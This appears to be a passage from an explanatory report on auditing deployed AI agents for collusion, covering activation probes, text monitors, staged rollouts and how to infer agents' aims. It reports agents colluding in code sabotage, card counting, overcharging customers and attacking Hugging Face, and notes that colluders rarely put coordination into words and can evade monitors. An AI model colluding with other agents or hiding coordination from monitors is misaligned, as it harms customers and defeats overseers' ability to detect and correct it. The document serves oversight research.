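Here z is the agent's list of activations and d is the direction. With two activations instead of thousands, if z = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the agent's score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

Collusion takes at least two agents, so the researchers combine information from all four agents in five ways. One method takes the average of the two highest scores and subtracts the average of the two lowest. Scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 and 0.3 give 1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5, which suggests that two agents differ from the other two.

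The results are in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the researchers trained the probes on 16 fields and tested them on the one left out, the best methods scored 1.00 on every model.

They then tested the same probes on unfamiliar tasks without retraining. In a blackjack game, one agent counts cards and tells a partner when to bet more, using a code agreed on beforehand. The best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00. Six other tasks, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, were harder. The best method's average score ranged from 0.93 on Llama to 0.72 on GPT-OSS, which produced usable collusion in only three of the six tasks.

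These scores come from whichever method did best, but an auditor would have to choose a method in advance. When Qwen agents sabotaged a system for testing and releasing software, one method scored 0.73 and another scored 0.28, well below what guessing would score.

AUROC is also a poor guide to how a probe would perform with few false alarms. On the six harder tasks, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1% of runs were collusive, only 28% of its flags would be right. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because these tasks had at most 36 honest runs, and a method with a true rate of about 8% could still raise no false alarms in 36 runs.

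The probes did even worse on collusion that nobody had planted. In this test, two Qwen agents judge each other's work, but a software fault stops them from sending enough text for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway, which the researchers counted as collusion. Two of the five methods scored 0.73 and 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise agents told to collude, which isn't what an auditor usually needs to find.

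### Why production has no labels

NARCBench can report detection rates because the researchers chose the colluders. To train a probe, they need examples they know are collusive and others they know are honest. To measure how often the probe misses collusion, they need to know which of the cases it didn't flag were collusive.

If the invented company investigates 20 flagged pairs of agents and confirms collusion in 8, then 40% of those flags were right. It can't calculate what share of all colluding pairs it found, because it doesn't know which of its agents colluded. It could also check 300 randomly chosen unflagged pairs, but even if it found no collusion, up to about 1% of the rest (about 1,250 pairs if it has 500 agents) could still be colluding.

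Confirmed cases from production are a biased sample because they include only the cases somebody noticed. A probe trained on them would learn to find similar cases.

Planting collusion in an experiment tells researchers which agents are colluding, but it also makes detection easier than it would be in production. In NARCBench, the colluders have different instructions from the honest agents, and the benchmark includes only runs in which both colluders coordinated and carried out the plan effectively. Real agents might coordinate only partially or abandon the plan. The main tests also always have two colluders among four agents, whereas someone auditing 500 agents wouldn't know how many were colluding.

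The company can still plant colluders in a simulation to check its own methods. If its monitor misses most of them, the company knows the monitor is poor, but catching all of them is much weaker evidence that the monitor would detect collusion nobody planted.

### Monitors that read text

A monitor that reads the agents' text needs no access to activations, but it has a similar problem with unprompted behaviour. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI monitors could detect two agents that each had a hidden role and had recognised each other in a simulated workplace chat. They set each monitor so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary agents.

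When agents received no advice on how to recognise each other, nine monitor set-ups caught between 17% and 45% of successful pairs. Monitors that were told what to look for caught 27% to 54%. Monitors based on Gemini and Claude that read the whole conversation afterwards caught only 22% and 38%, compared with 82% and 78% when the researchers had advised the agents. A company that tested its monitor only on agents that had received such advice could therefore badly overestimate how well it works.

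The chats had at most seven agents, and the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest. Newer monitors may be better at detecting collusion, but newer agents may also be better at hiding it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the invented company would wrongly flag about 25 of its 500 agents, and by these figures it would have at most a 50% chance of catching a pair that was colluding.

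Text monitors also did badly on NARCBench's blackjack game. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusive when told to look for suspicious behaviour, so an auditor couldn't use its answers to tell collusive games from honest ones.

### Experiments inside production

A deployer can run some experiments on its real agents without access to the model. These have an important advantage over simulations, because the customers are real and there is no artificial setting for agents to notice. But they can also harm those customers. If the company suspects that notes in the photograph folder raise prices, it shouldn't let half its agents keep overcharging people for months to find out. It can often learn what it needs from how it introduces or closes a channel.

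A staged rollout changes one group at a time. Suppose the company decides to stop its agents from reading one another's notes, and does so for five product groups on five different days, in random order. If each group's prices fall on the day it loses the notes and on no other day, coincidence is a poor explanation, because only one of the 120 possible orders would match those falls. If all five groups' prices fall on the same day, the company should look for another cause.

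For a shorter trial, the company could divide its agents into ten teams and let five chosen at random see one another's notes for two days, while the other five see only their own. There are 252 ways to choose five teams from ten. If sharing notes has no effect, the chance that the five teams with visible notes have the five largest price rises is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. With six teams, there are only 20 ways to choose three, so even the clearest result would have a 5% chance of occurring without any effect.

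The company should give or withhold the notes by whole team because agents that work together pass on what they read. If steel agents with the notes raise their quotes, steel agents without them may follow, and the difference between the groups will then understate the notes' effect. Putting all the steel agents in one team reduces this problem, but a change in the steel market then affects only that team and could be mistaken for an effect of the notes. Using more teams makes that mistake less likely.

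An outage can serve as a natural experiment because it removes a channel without the auditor's intervention. Suppose the photograph folder fails for two hours. Agents that use the folder quote 8% above the usual price when it is working and 5% above during the outage. Other agents go from 4% above to 3.5%. The first group's markup fell by 3 percentage points and the second's by 0.5, so the company can provisionally attribute the 2.5-point difference to the folder.

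That estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the outage. The assumption fails if the agents caused the outage, because it would then have begun when they were unusually busy. OpenAI's repository outage of 4 July, which its agents caused, has this problem. That outage also interrupted the evaluations and cleared the message board, so a comparison of behaviour before and after would mix the effects of the two changes. An outage also stops only new messages, so agent 42 can still use the price it read at 09:15 after the folder fails at 14:00.

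All of these methods require records of exactly when each agent had access to each channel. The company should also decide before a rollout which outcome it will measure, because if it looks at prices, profits, response times and complaints, one of them may well seem to change by chance.

### Are text and actions enough?

One argument for relying on text and actions is that agents can't overcharge a customer or break into a company without acting, and any deployer can record what its agents do. The largest known cases were also visible in text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed the attack at length, and OpenAI claims that monitors reading such transcripts would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

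Text is also evidence that people can argue about. A manager can read agent 117's note about customer 88 and ask whether it had an innocent purpose, but a probe score of 2.0 comes with no explanation to check or dispute. Probe scores have so far been least reliable on unprompted collusion, where most of NARCBench's methods did no better than guessing.

The known cases of collusion are mostly those that text could reveal, so agents that coordinated without saying so would be missing from the list. In the task where Qwen agents approved each other's work, they put the coordination into words in only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes. In the blackjack game, activations separated the colluders almost perfectly, while text monitors could not. Developers also report that reasoning is getting harder to monitor, so a method that works now may fail on next year's models.

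An agent's activations may also be harder for it to control than its words. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which probes still ranked colluders above other agents well after the agents learned they were being monitored, but the share of colluders caught at a fixed alarm threshold could drop sharply.

Rose and colleagues present activations as an addition to text monitoring, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Davies and Bearman suggest a useful way to test how much reasoning helps a monitor. One monitor receives only the actions, another only the reasoning and a third everything, and all three are tested on the same cases. A fourth monitor could receive activations as well. All three developers already publish some comparisons with and without reasoning, but they use different tasks and measures.

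A company that uses a hosted model has little real choice of method. It can observe text, actions and outcomes, and it can intervene, which would be enough to investigate a case like the shared folder but not to declare its agents free of collusion. Providers and companies that run open weights have good reason to try probes as well, to help choose which transcripts to read first. Probes would deserve more weight if they caught unprompted collusion in ordinary deployments with few false alarms, but nobody has shown this yet.

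### The aim behind coordination

None of these records contains an aim in the way that a log contains a price. An auditor has to infer it, and an agent's silence is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose an auditor thinks collusion is as likely as not, and that honest agents never state a plan to collude. If colluders also stay silent 99.1% of the time, as in 227 of the 229 episodes above, finding no plan should lower the probability of collusion from 50% to:

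0.991 / (0.991 + 1) = 49.8%

The 99.1% figure comes from a single task, and other agents may be more talkative. Rose and colleagues say the 229 episodes need further analysis to tell whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged the work badly.

A stated plan is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, agents often planned to collude and then acted normally. The plan should come before the agents' actions and match them.

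The most useful evidence comes from situations in which two possible aims would lead to different actions. Take the invented company's purchasing agents, which seem to overpay its selling agents so that the selling agents meet their targets. They might instead just be bad at estimating prices. The company can compare what they pay in three situations:

- The seller is a colleague that has not met its target. Both explanations predict overpayment.
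- The seller is a colleague that has already met its target. Only bad estimation predicts overpayment.
- The seller is an outside firm with the same goods. Again, only bad estimation predicts overpayment.

If the agents overpay by 8% in the first situation and by 1% in the other two, helping colleagues is a much better explanation. If they overpay by 8% in all three, they probably need better price data. The company may find all three situations in its existing logs, but colleagues that have met their targets may also sell different goods, which could explain the difference. It can settle the question by simulating the same negotiation and changing only the target.

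Selective concealment is also evidence of a hidden aim. Suppose the purchasing agents tell the selling agents that they are paying extra to help, but tell the company that the price reflects quality. The company should check whether the purchasing agents leave out other details too, because an agent that writes short reports about everything may not be hiding anything. If the agents report the extra payments and ask whether they are acceptable, that is good evidence against a hidden aim, even if the company objects to them.

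An innocent explanation becomes more likely if the behaviour stops when the company corrects a mistake. For example, an old instruction might tell purchasing agents to "support colleagues' targets", and the overpayments might stop once the company deletes it. Finding the same pattern in agents that work alone would also be evidence against a joint plan. If the overpayments continue after the company has removed the instruction, supplied accurate prices and forbidden overpaying, innocent explanations become much harder to believe.

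Activations can't yet show what an agent is trying to achieve. A high NARCBench score means only that the agent's activations resemble those of agents that researchers told to collude. But with access to the weights, an experimenter can repeat the same decision many times with different targets, partners and instructions, without the risk that the provider will change the model partway through.

A finding about agents' aims should name the explanations the auditor compared and the situations that distinguished them. For example, another auditor can test the claim that "the agents overpaid colleagues only when this helped them meet their targets." But the company can't test every situation. Agents that help colleagues only on contracts above €1 million would look honest in every test with smaller contracts.
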